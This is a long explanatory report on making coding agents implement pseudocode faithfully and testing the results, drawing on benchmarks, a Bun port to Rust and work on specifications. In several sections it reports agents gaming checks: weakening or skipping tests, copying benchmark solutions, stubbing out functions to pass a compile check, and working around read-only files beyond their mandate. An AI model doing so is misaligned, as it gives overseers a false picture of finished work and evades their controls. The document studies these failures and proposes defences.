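The closest available measurements of departures concern rules for how an agent should work. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) added requirements to 358 tasks in real repositories, such as changing only certain files, reproducing a bug before fixing it, or reporting which tests the agent ran. The best of 19 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 in the program Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 19.0% of the tasks. Adding the requirements changed the share of tasks that agents solved by less than one percentage point on average, so solving a task gave little indication of whether the agent had followed them.

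An agent may also follow a rule only because it would have done the same thing without it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separate results for rules that oppose what models do by default. Twelve models followed 72.1 to 85.9% of all rules, but 66.1 to 78.6% of those that opposed their defaults. Each model's score was lower on these rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Failures were concentrated in rules that require an action, which suggests that an author should look first for missing steps.

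Most of these rules concern style, workflow and the use of tools, and a language model helped judge 86.8% of the results. A step in pseudocode describes what the program must do and may be harder to overlook. The absolute rates therefore don't apply to pseudocode, but the difference between ordinary and unusual rules probably does. In the commission function, the loop needs less checking than an unusual rounding rule.

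### Why models depart from the text

The best-supported explanation is that models reproduce patterns that were common in their training data. This fits the results for altered tasks and for rules that conflict with a model's habits. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) also found that 15 models mostly wrote the same algorithms for graph problems, though none copied a known solution word for word. Such agreement could also mean that one algorithm suits the problem best. An experiment in *DivAlgo* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Some prompts named the strategies of two human solutions, yet the models still covered fewer strategies than people did. The gap was largest when the solutions differed only in their data structures, with 79.6% coverage for people and 23.3% for models.

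None of these experiments traces a particular departure to particular training data, and some departures have a simpler explanation, which is that the model can't implement the step. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), weaker agents received explicit strategies for languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. They usually accepted the strategy but couldn't carry it out reliably. Splitting a step into smaller ones may help in such cases, but if the model replaces the step out of habit, a sentence such as "this differs from the standard method" may work better.

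A second possible cause is training that rewards a model for passing tests. If no test covers a line of the pseudocode, the reward is the same whether or not the program follows that line, so the training does not encourage the model to preserve it. The direct evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B either to imitate correct solutions or to earn rewards for passing tests. They calculated an index that rises when accuracy falls on altered tasks while the programs still resemble the original solutions. The index rose from 0.07 to 0.18 after imitation, but only to 0.08 after training with rewards. In this experiment, imitation encouraged familiar solutions more than rewards did.

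Jang and colleagues found some signs in the other direction. On altered competition problems whose conditions the models had evidently understood, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 59% correctly, while QwQ-32B, a related model trained for long reasoning, answered 49% correctly. The margins of error overlap, and the problems contained no code. Goel and colleagues observed that models that solved more of the longer tasks in another benchmark, DeepSWE, also left more unneeded code. They found no such relationship on SWE-bench Verified, so a general effect of training for success remains unproven.

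In their analysis, 83% of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified came from steps in which the agent was writing the fix, and only 4% came from debugging steps. Asking the agent to tidy up afterwards therefore won't remove much by itself. When the models reviewed their own patches, they found only about a third of the unneeded code.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that pseudocode has less influence in a long context with thousands of lines of existing code. This idea would explain why a model copies a project's usual rounding method instead of using the one in the pseudocode. But in a small test of conflicting instructions in *Harness-IF*, the outcome didn't depend simply on how early or late an instruction appeared. System instructions, project files and user requests generally took precedence over tool descriptions. A proper test would keep the pseudocode fixed and vary the amount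 of surrounding code, especially code that follows a different rule.

Code the model has already written can also lead it away from the pseudocode. *SemGuard* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a program that should balance a string of brackets. An early line recorded only the first bracket instead of counting the unmatched ones, and the following lines built on that mistake. The example comes from a small model, but it suggests regenerating a function from the first wrong line rather than patching the end.

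### When a clear line looks wrong

Unlike the earlier examples, where the pseudocode was right, a harder case is one where the model suspects that the pseudocode misstates what the author wants. Take the line "if refunded, skip it" in the commission function, and suppose the shop's database also marks partly refunded orders as refunded, so the line unambiguously skips them too. A model might reasonably suspect that the author wants commission on the amount the shop keeps, but some shops may deliberately pay nothing on such orders. The table shows the commission on an order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded.

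| What the model does | Author wants commission on the amount kept | Author wants no commission on refunded orders |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | 0.00, wrong | 0.00, right |
| Follows its guess | 0.30, right | 0.30, wrong |
| Stops to ask | 0.30, after a useful question | 0.00, after a needless question |

Let p be the probability that the author wants the guessed rule, a the damage from wrongly following the text, b the damage from a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question. If these are the only two possible rules and the author answers correctly, the expected costs are:

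- following the text: p × a
- following the guess: (1 − p) × b
- asking: c

If p = 0.8 and both kinds of mistake do equal damage, guessing is much better than following the text, with an expected damage of 0.2a instead of 0.8a. But a wrong guess may do more damage because it is harder to trace. An author who finds a commission of 0 can look at the pseudocode and see why. If the code contains an unannounced rule, the pseudocode will mislead anyone who relies on it to explain the result. If b is five times a, the expected damage from guessing rises to 1.0a, and following the text is better. Asking is best whenever c is smaller than the expected damage from either alternative, which will often be true for a rule that decides someone's pay.

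The model can't know these values exactly, and it may be running overnight with nobody to answer questions. In that case, it can implement the line as written and report the suspected mistake with an example: "An order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded earns 0. Did you want 0.30?" This keeps the code and the pseudocode in agreement, and the author can correct both in the morning. But if the program will pay agents or delete data before anyone reads the report, the model should leave that action undone until it has an answer.

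Coding agents seldom ask such questions unprompted, so the author should request them. A suitable instruction is "Implement each line as written. If a line seems wrong, don't change it, but give me an input and the two possible results."

### Developers' rules and intent alignment

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. If the intention is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When acting on a user's behalf, it should be especially careful about misunderstandings with irreversible consequences.

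Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In an example close to the refund case, a user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them. The constitution also says that Claude should not do something other than what the user requested unless explicitly asked. For the refund line, this favours reporting the problem over silently rewriting the rule. The Model Spec leaves somewhat more room for a guess, provided the model discloses it. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and the system cards show that models don't always follow it.

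In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This is now usually called intent alignment. An aligned AI can still misunderstand its user. In Christiano's example, an aligned AI buys apples because it believes the user likes them, although the user prefers oranges.

A model that changes the refund rule because it expects the author to want the change is in the same position. So are many of the agents that Lim and Neo call overeager, which exceed their mandate while pursuing the user's goals. A model that suspects a mistake and silently implements it follows the text but makes little effort to do what the author wants. Intent alignment is therefore a reason to disclose the doubt, but it can't guarantee the right commission, because even a model that is trying to help may not know which orders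 the shop pays commission on.

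## Testing the code against the author's intention

A test can show whether the code calculates commission on the orders the author intended. It runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The *test oracle* is the source of the expected result. For the commission function, it could be the author's calculation, a past payment that the shop and its agent both accepted as correct, or an older program that does the same job.

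Researchers call the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle, or source of expected results, the oracle problem. A computer can generate thousands of inputs, but *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) explains that the expected results must capture the intended design, not just what the program already does. Lahiri counts even a single expected output as a formal statement of what the user wants.

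The generated code can't supply that statement. Suppose the function rounds only the total, and a developer runs it on three orders of 2.50, sees 0.38 and copies this number into a test. The test compares the function with itself, so it will pass as long as nobody changes the function. Such a regression test is useful later because it fails when a change alters existing behaviour, but it doesn't show that the original behaviour was right.

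The author should therefore work out the expected result, here 0.39, before looking at the code's output. If the two differ, the author should check both, because people also miscalculate.

### Tests that a model writes after seeing the code

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured what happens when language models write tests for existing code that contains a bug. Eleven models from 2025 wrote tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects that includes the code before and after each repair. The researchers ran every test on both versions. A test that passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one treats the bug as correct behavior, while a test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one catches the bug.

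One of the methods compares two pieces of text, which Java can store in different forms. The buggy version treats "abc" stored in one form as different from "abc" stored in another. A model that saw this version wrote a test that requires this incorrect result. The table gives averages over all models.

| What the model saw | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
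| The buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The buggy code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |

The models wrote the descriptions themselves, from the buggy code. In every condition, they also received the method's name, its inputs and the rest of the class.

A model shown the buggy code was about eight times as likely to write a test that asserts the buggy behavior, and the share of its tests that caught the bug fell by almost two thirds. But over 90% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the repaired code. Most generated tests therefore neither asserted the bug nor caught it, because they never used an input for which the bug changed the result.

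When shown buggy code, models with extended reasoning wrote more tests that asserted the bug than models that answered directly (an average of 4.6% of their tests, compared with 2.9%). When shown the repaired code, they wrote more tests that catch the bug. They were apparently better at working out what the code does, which helps only if the code is right. The study includes no current models, but it gives little reason to expect that a more capable model would avoid the problem.

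The last two rows of the table matter most to someone who works from pseudocode. Adding a description helped very little while the code remained visible, but replacing the code with the description raised the average number of methods whose bug at least one test caught from 45 to 73. Even models that saw neither the code nor the description caught the bug in 55 methods, ten more than models that saw the buggy code. An author with pseudocode is in a better position than Zhao and colleagues were, because the pseudocode existed before the code and can't have inherited its bugs.

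Two other studies also hide the code from the model that writes the expected results. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models derive expected results from written requirements for ten real bugs, and these results agreed with the requirements more often than with the software. The researchers wrote each requirement from the bug's repair, so it addressed exactly the behavior in question, which pseudocode often doesn't. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes a procedure that an author can copy. It keeps only the inputs of the generated tests and has a model fill in the expected results from the task description. A model that has read the code can then still suggest unusual inputs, because a badly chosen input does no harm.

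Many test-writing tools add a further bias, because they keep only tests that pass. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into 145 past code changes in the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They used only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty change and revised it up to six times, until it passed and covered the changed lines. Depending on the library, 8 to 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behavior and 2.4 to 4.8% revealed the fault.

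The procedure largely causes this imbalance, because a test that reveals the fault fails on the faulty code, and the model had to keep revising failing tests. The few revealing tests that were counted still failed after the last revision, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The experiment is more informative about what happens to the tests as the libraries change. Charoosaei and colleagues applied the same faults to later versions of the libraries, and 83 to 91% of the tests that asserted a fault still did so at the end of the period studied. If someone repairs such a fault, the test fails on the correct code, and a developer may conclude that the repair broke something.

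The *Pseudo2CodeQA* pipeline also includes the finished code in its test writer's prompt. An author who uses a similar pipeline can improve it by leaving the code out. If the pseudocode doesn't specify how to round half a cent, the test writer would still have to guess, and may guess the same as the model that wrote the code.

### Inputs that make a difference

Even when its expected results are correct, a test is useful only if wrong programs fail it. The eight candidate programs from the comparison of the model's assumptions differ in whether they count the end day, how they round half a cent, and whether they round each fee or only the total. All the orders in the table have a rate of 5%.

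| Test input | Result the author wants | Results of the eight programs |
|---|---|---|
| Three orders of 10.00 in the middle of the period | 1.50 | 1.50 from all eight |
| Three orders of 2.50, one of them on the end day | 0.39 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24 from one program each; 0.38 and 0.25 from two each |
| One order of 2.50 in the middle of the period | 0.13 | 0.13 from four, 0.12 from four |
| One order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded | 0.30 | 0 from all eight, if they skip partly refunded orders |

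All eight programs pass the test with three orders of 10.00, so passing it doesn't show which of them the author has. Yet the test runs almost every line of the function, so it would score high on *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests execute. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports a strong link between such scores and the number of bugs that tests find, but only where the model wrote the tests from correct code. According to the paper, coverage of buggy code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the bug.

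The test with three orders of 2.50 distinguishes most of the programs, and the test with a single order distinguishes the rest. An author who wants 0.39 doesn't strictly need the second test, but small tests make it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the single order returns 0.12, the tie rule is wrong, whereas the cause of a 0.36 for three orders takes a little working out.

An author who forgot partial refunds in the pseudocode is unlikely to think of testing them. It helps to take a few test inputs from real records, because last month's orders contain cases the author may have forgotten, such as partial refunds, missing fields and late-night purchases.

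### Checking rules instead of single results

An author who works out expected results by hand can write only a few dozen tests. Three methods let a computer run thousands, because each method checks a rule that holds for many inputs. The table gives one rule for each method.

| Method | Rule for the commission function | Mistakes that break the rule | Mistakes that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | If all orders fall within the period, the result is within half a cent per order of the rate times the total amount kept | Leaving out the end day; skipping partly refunded orders | Either kind of rounding mistake |
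| Metamorphic testing | The results for 1–15 March and 16–31 March add up to the result for 1–31 March | Leaving out the end day; rounding only the total | The wrong tie rule; skipping partly refunded orders |
| Differential testing | The function agrees with a slow reference version | Any mistake that the reference version doesn't share | Mistakes that both versions share |

In *property-based testing*, the author states something that must be true of every result, and a tool looks for an input that violates it. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, generates random inputs and simplifies a failing one. For three orders of 2.50, the exact commission is 0.375, and the rule in the table allows anything from 0.36 to 0.39. All four programs that count the end day pass, and the four that leave it out return 0.24 to 0.26 and fail. The commission on an order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded must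 be between 0.295 and 0.305, so a program that returns 0 fails as well. The tool finds this mistake even if all eight programs make it, but only if the author has it generate partial refunds, which again requires knowing that they exist.

*Metamorphic testing* compares the results of related inputs, so the author doesn't need to know the correct result for any of them. For example, the commission for March should equal the sum of the commissions for its two halves. Suppose there are two orders of 2.50, one on 15 March and one on 20 March. A program that rounds each fee up and counts the end day returns 0.26 for the month and 0.13 for each half, which is consistent. A program that rounds only the total returns 0.25 for the month, but its results for the halves add up to 0.26 or 0.24, depending on the tie rule. A program that leaves out the end day omits the 15 March order from the first half.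 This one comparison rules out six of the eight programs.

The two remaining programs differ only in how they round half a cent. The comparison can't distinguish them because both are consistent, and a function that always returns 0 would also pass. So the author still needs a few tests with worked-out results, such as 0.13 for a single order of 2.50.

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It works best when one program is known to be correct, as it usually is when a developer translates existing software into another language. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* points out that developers can automatically check a translated program against its original, while newly generated code needs hand-written expected results or human judgement.

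Pseudocode has no such original, unless someone writes a slow reference version. Suppose the production code for the commission function is a long database query that handles a hundred thousand orders in batches. The reference version could be a plain loop that uses exact fractions and takes one order at a time. It may take an hour to run, but it is short enough for the author to check line by line. If the production code is already a plain loop, a second one is less useful as a check. A model shouldn't write the reference version from the same pseudocode, because it may fill a gap the same way the production code does. Richter and Papadakis found that all ten of their programs implemented the same wrong reading.

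The author can also check the code against existing records. If the shop has calculated commissions in a spreadsheet until now, the author can run the new function on last year's orders and compare the results with the spreadsheet. Some differences will come from mistakes in the spreadsheet or changes that the author wanted, so someone has to look at each one.

### A port with over a million checks

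The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, shows how much an original program and a large set of tests can achieve, and what they still miss. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust. The port took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost around $165,000 at the public price. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes the model, so his account is not independent.

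Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, and could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Nobody had skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

He nevertheless lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code registered a file for live reloading inside an assertion, a statement that checks a condition. Zig ran this step in every build. The Rust code used an assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so those builds did not register the file, and live reloading failed in some projects. An author should therefore run the tests on the build that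 users will get.

In another case, a temporary value left in the translation reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. A test with a few hundred files can't reveal this fault. A third regression made the program crash on certain texts with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte.

Nineteen regressions are few for a change of a million lines, though the count includes only those that somebody noticed. The conditions were also close to ideal, because the intended behaviour existed as a running program and years of work had gone into the tests. An author who starts from pseudocode has neither, so passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the code does what the author intended.

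Most projects that teams want to translate have no tests like Bun's. Anthropic's guide to large migrations describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, moved a Python program to TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. After all seven matched, Claude designed more tests, ran them four nights in a row, and found small problems that the scenarios had missed.

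### How many random tests are enough

Property-based, metamorphic and differential tests usually draw their inputs at random, so a rare fault can escape them. Suppose a fault affects a share p of the inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test independently has a probability p = 0.001 of exposing the fault, a thousand tests miss it 37% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To find it with 95% probability, the author needs to run enough tests, n, that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is 2,995 tests when rounded up. For small p, this is close to 3/p.

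The table applies the formula to the commission function, with one random order per test.

| The fault appears when | Share of inputs | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| The order is from the last day of a 31-day month | 1 in 31 | 92 |
| The two tie rules give different fees, at a rate of 5% | 1 in 40 | 119 |
| The order is from the last day and partly refunded, if 1 order in 20 is | 1 in 620 | 1,856 |

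The second row assumes that all amounts are equally likely. One amount in twenty has a fee that ends in half a cent, but the two rules give different results for only half of these. The fee on an order of 2.70, for example, is 0.135, which rounds to 0.14 under both. The third row shows how quickly the numbers grow when a fault requires two conditions at once.

An author who suspects a particular fault should choose an input that would expose it, since one order of 2.50 is as effective as 119 random ones. Random tests are for finding faults that nobody has thought of. An author can combine the two by having the generator place half of the orders on the first or last day of the period, so that far more of the test inputs can expose faults at the boundaries.

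The formula also gives a limit on what a successful run proves. If a thousand random tests all pass, a fault that affects more than about 0.3% of inputs is unlikely, because the tests would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. A shop with 100,000 orders a year could still charge up to 300 wrong fees in that time.

Both calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the real ones and that the test detects the fault when it occurs. If the generator never produces a refund, p is zero for every mistake about refunds. The property-based rule in the earlier table allows half a cent per order, so no number of tests will detect the wrong tie rule.

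*Fuzzing* has this limitation too, but it runs a very large number of tests. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly damaged inputs and mostly checks for crashes. After the port, Sumner's team set up continuous fuzzing for all of Bun's parsers, the components that read code and data files. By July 2026 the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed repairs. Those repairs are useful, but fuzzing would usually miss a commission function that pays the wrong amount, because the function doesn't crash.

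### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* measures whether a set of tests would detect mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. It then runs the tests on every mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If all pass, the mutant survives, and the author has found a mistake that the tests would miss.

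Suppose the author has a correct commission function and three tests. The first test has three orders of 2.50, one of them on the end day. The second has a single order of 2.50, and the third has an order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded.

| Change to the function | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Adds the refund to the amount instead of subtracting it | Killed: the order of 10.00 earns 0.70 instead of 0.30 |
| Rounds half a cent to the even digit | Killed: the single order earns 0.12 instead of 0.13 |
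| Counts orders after the start day instead of from the start day | Survives |
| Removes a line that skips orders on which the shop kept nothing | Survives |

The third change reveals a missing test, since none of the orders is from the first day of the period. The author can add one that expects 0.50 for an order of 10.00 on that day. The last change doesn't affect the results, because an order on which the shop kept nothing earns a fee of 0 with or without the line. No test can kill such an *equivalent mutant*, and no program can recognise all of them, so someone has to read and judge the surviving mutants.

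Even the tests of well-known libraries miss many mutants. Charoosaei and colleagues generated 60,780 mutants in and around the functions that 145 code changes had modified. The existing tests killed 59% of the usable mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. Some of the survivors were equivalent to the original code, but tests written by a model killed 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. The sample favours changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover, so those tests probably do better across the libraries as a whole.

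A high mutation score doesn't show that the tests expect the right results. If the author meant the function to pay something on partly refunded orders, but it pays nothing and a test expects 0, that test will kill mutants that pay something. It would also reject the program the author intended. Mutation testing also changes only existing code, so if the function has no line that deals with partial refunds, there is no such line to mutate.

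A full run can take hours because the tool repeats the tests for every mutant, but a small manual version is often enough. Anthropic's guide recommends checking that the tests pass on the original program, then that they fail on deliberately broken code. The commission function's author could change the tie rule, the end day and the refund line by hand, one at a time, in a few minutes.

### Tests that reject correct code

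A failing test doesn't always mean the code is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from Python projects, and three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. For the audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts.

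They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide, because they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws. The audited problems were ones that a model kept failing, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, so at least 16% of all 500 had flaws.

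In one narrow case, the task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In one wide case, a change to the mathematics library SymPy had solved three separate problems. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

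OpenAI also found that some models could reproduce answers from their training data. One task in the web framework Django required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 added the parameter, and its reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. The model's code passed the test, but a developer who had only the description would probably have failed.

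OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit also found tests so lenient that they passed incomplete solutions. An automated review found this flaw in 4.1% of the tasks, while engineers found it in 9.4%. Lenient tests are evidently harder to notice than overly strict ones, because people rarely investigate a test that passes.

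An author's own tests can have the same flaws. A test for the commission function is too narrow if it requires a call to a helper function named `round_fee`, because the pseudocode leaves the model free to organise the code differently. It is too wide if it requires an April refund to reduce the commission for March, because the pseudocode doesn't specify this. The author should then add the missing rule to the pseudocode so that the model can implement it.

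Tests can also require behaviour that the author never intended. One of Bun's tests expected an error for a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels, because the old version ran out of memory for nested calls and had to stop cleanly. The Rust version needed less of this memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Before changing the code, an author should compare a failed test's expected result with the pseudocode and ask whether a user would care about the difference.

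### Code that satisfies the tests and little else

A model that works until the tests pass may still not have solved the task. In Ma and colleagues' example, a data table passed 221 of 222 tests without the library that the task required. An agent may also write code that handles only the tested inputs, weaken or skip a test, or copy an existing answer. According to The Decoder, the analysis company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

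A model can do this without intending to deceive. During the Bun port, Claude took the instruction to get all the code to compile as permission to replace functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. A program could check whether the code compiled, and stand-ins were the easiest way to pass that check. Sumner noticed them because he was reading the output, and he changed the instructions for the models that reviewed the code. An instruction to make all tests pass can lead to the same kind of shortcut.

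The author can make shortcuts harder by keeping some of the tests where the agent can't read them and by generating new random inputs for each run, so that code written for particular inputs fails. The author can also compare the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run to detect skipped or deleted tests.

### Who writes, sees and changes the tests

These findings suggest dividing the work on tests as follows.

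| Who | Writes | Sees | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | The rules and the expected results | Everything | The pseudocode and the tests |
| The model that proposes tests | Inputs, and expected results for the author to approve | The pseudocode and the function's name and inputs, but not the code | Only its own proposals |
| The model that writes the code | The code, and extra tests for its own use | The pseudocode and some of the tests | The code and its extra tests |

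The author doesn't have to write the tests, but has to confirm each expected result that matters. For the commission function, this could mean confirming about ten examples and the rule about the two halves of the month. If a model proposes an expected result, the author should calculate the result before reading the proposal, because a plausible number such as 0.38 is easy to accept.

The agent that writes the code should see some of the tests. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, agents that couldn't use the tests delivered incomplete work. Examples also clarify the pseudocode, and an agent that can run them will correct many of its own errors. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent the examples that belong to the pseudocode and hold back others that test the same rules with different numbers. For example, the agent might see that an order of 2.50 earns 0.13, while a hidden test checks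 that an order of 6.50 earns 0.33.

Once the agent learns why its code failed a hidden test, that test is no longer hidden. The author can describe the broken rule without giving the input, or replace the test afterwards. Replacing it takes no effort with property-based tests, since every run can use new inputs.

The agent shouldn't be able to change the author's tests. Telling it not to may not be enough, because agents sometimes work around restrictions, as Lim and Neo found with read-only files. Keeping the authoritative copy of the tests outside the agent's workspace, and running that copy before accepting the code, is safer. A test may still be wrong. If the agent thinks so, it should report the input, the expected result and the line of pseudocode that contradicts it, and leave the correction to the author.

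## Stating and proving what the code must do

A test with a worked-out result covers one input. A *specification* states what must be true for every permitted input, usually without describing how the program should achieve it. Pseudocode lists the steps and leaves the reader to work out what they achieve. For example, pseudocode for sorting numbers might list which neighbours to compare and when to swap them, while a specification would require the result to contain the same numbers as the original list, in ascending order.

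A specification for a single function usually has two parts, together called a *contract*. The *precondition* says which inputs the function must handle, and the *postcondition* is a checkable statement of what must be true of its result. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) points out that a contract needs no mathematical symbols. A Python function that takes the input and the result and returns true or false is enough, because a computer can run it. Such a function can still check too little. If the postcondition for an ascending sort requires only that the result be as long as the original list, it accepts a list in descending order.

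Preconditions matter because a tool that searches for errors will try inputs that never occur. Suppose the commission function's postcondition is that the commission is never negative. A tool might try an order of 10.00 with a refund of 12.00, get a commission of -0.10 and report an error. The author can exclude such refunds in the precondition, or may realise that the shop sometimes refunds postage, so the pseudocode has another gap. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), GPT-5 wrote contracts from a function's documentation without seeing its code. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a contract, then found a real bug in a function that computes angles.

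### From tests to languages that produce the code

Lahiri arranges specifications on a scale. The examples in the table are for the commission function.

| Level | Example | How a computer checks it | What a success covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | An order of 2.50 at 5% earns 0.13 | Runs the function on this input | This input |
| Code contracts | A postcondition in Python | Evaluates it after each call | Every call so far |
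| Logical contracts | The same postcondition in a language such as Dafny | Proves it before the program runs | Every permitted input |
| Domain-specific languages | The shop's rules in a language made for commissions | Translates the rules into code | Every permitted input, if the translator is correct |

Developers can use the first two levels in any common language. Unlike tests, a code contract checks the orders customers actually place, including kinds the author never thought of. If the result violates the postcondition, the program can stop before it pays the agent. But the contract reveals a mistake only when an order triggers it, perhaps months after release, and checking the contract takes time on every call.

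3DGen, a system that Lahiri describes, uses language models to turn the prose standards for internet protocols into specifications in a small language called 3D. A conventional tool then translates the specifications into C or Rust programs that read the protocol's messages, and guarantees that the programs match the specifications. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 standard formats. A model can still misread the prose standard, so 3DGen generates test messages to help find mistakes in the specification. This effort makes sense for formats that many devices have to read safely. For one shop's commission rules, designing a language and a translator proven correct would take far more work than checking the code.

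### A postcondition that settles an ambiguity

A postcondition can decide between the two meanings of "remove duplicates". Lahiri's postcondition for the developer who wants every repeated number removed makes two demands:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it accepts 1, 3, 4. It rejects 1, 2, 3, 4, because 2 occurs twice in the original.

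However, the postcondition also accepts 4, 3, 1 and even 1, 1, 3, 4, because both contain all the numbers that occur once in the original and no others. A developer who cares about the order, or who doesn't want new duplicates, has to write "The result is the original list, in its original order, without any number that occurs more than once", which is almost a program. For some functions, a specification that rules out every wrong result is close to the code, so it provides less of an independent check.

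The language of the specification doesn't prevent a misreading either. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a data set in which GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for the same task. GPT-4 assumed that the function should keep one copy of each number, although the task's tests require the other result. A proof would confirm that a program that keeps one copy satisfies this specification.

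### Soundness and completeness

A specification can fail by rejecting programs that do what the author wants or by accepting programs that don't. Let U be the set of programs that do what the author wants and S the set of programs that satisfy the specification.

- The specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct program, so U ⊆ S.
- The specification is *complete* if it rejects every incorrect program, so S ⊆ U.

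A postcondition that is always true is sound, because it accepts everything, but it catches no mistakes. One that is always false is complete, but no program satisfies it. Some papers, including *VERINA* (2025), swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete".

An example from Lahiri's 2024 study shows how easily people miss a lack of completeness. The task is to find the common elements of two arrays, a and b. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification with two demands, and the experts who reviewed it labelled it strong:

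- for all x: x in result ⇒ (x in a and x in b)
- no number appears twice in result

The arrow in the first line means "implies", so the line limits what the result may contain but doesn't require it to contain anything. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right result is [4, 5], but the specification also accepts [4], [5] and the empty list. A function that always returns an empty list would therefore pass. Replacing the implication with an equivalence (⇔) fixes this by requiring the result to include every number that appears in both arrays.

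Nobody can list all correct and incorrect programs, so Lahiri estimates both properties from tests. Let T be a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o. Let φ(i, o) be true if the specification accepts o as the result for i. The estimate for soundness checks that

φ(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T.

For completeness, a script changes the correct outputs, for example by dropping an element from a list or adding a small number to an integer. If M is the set of inputs with altered outputs, the score is

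(number of pairs in M for which φ is false) / (number of pairs in M).

The specification for common elements accepted the altered outputs 4 and 5 and scored 0.6. Neither calculation needs any program, so an author can check a specification before a model writes the code.

Lahiri used the Dafny verifier for these checks, because a computer can't simply run a statement about "all x". The method worked on 64 of the 153 specifications in the data set. Some of the others failed because his script could not read them, and some because the verifier had trouble with definitions that refer to themselves or with statements that something exists. On the 64, the scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels. They also showed that the experts had rated at least two more specifications too highly. One was for the largest difference between two numbers in a list, but it required only that no difference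 exceed the result. For the list 2, 5, 9, it accepts the correct answer, 7, but also accepts 100.

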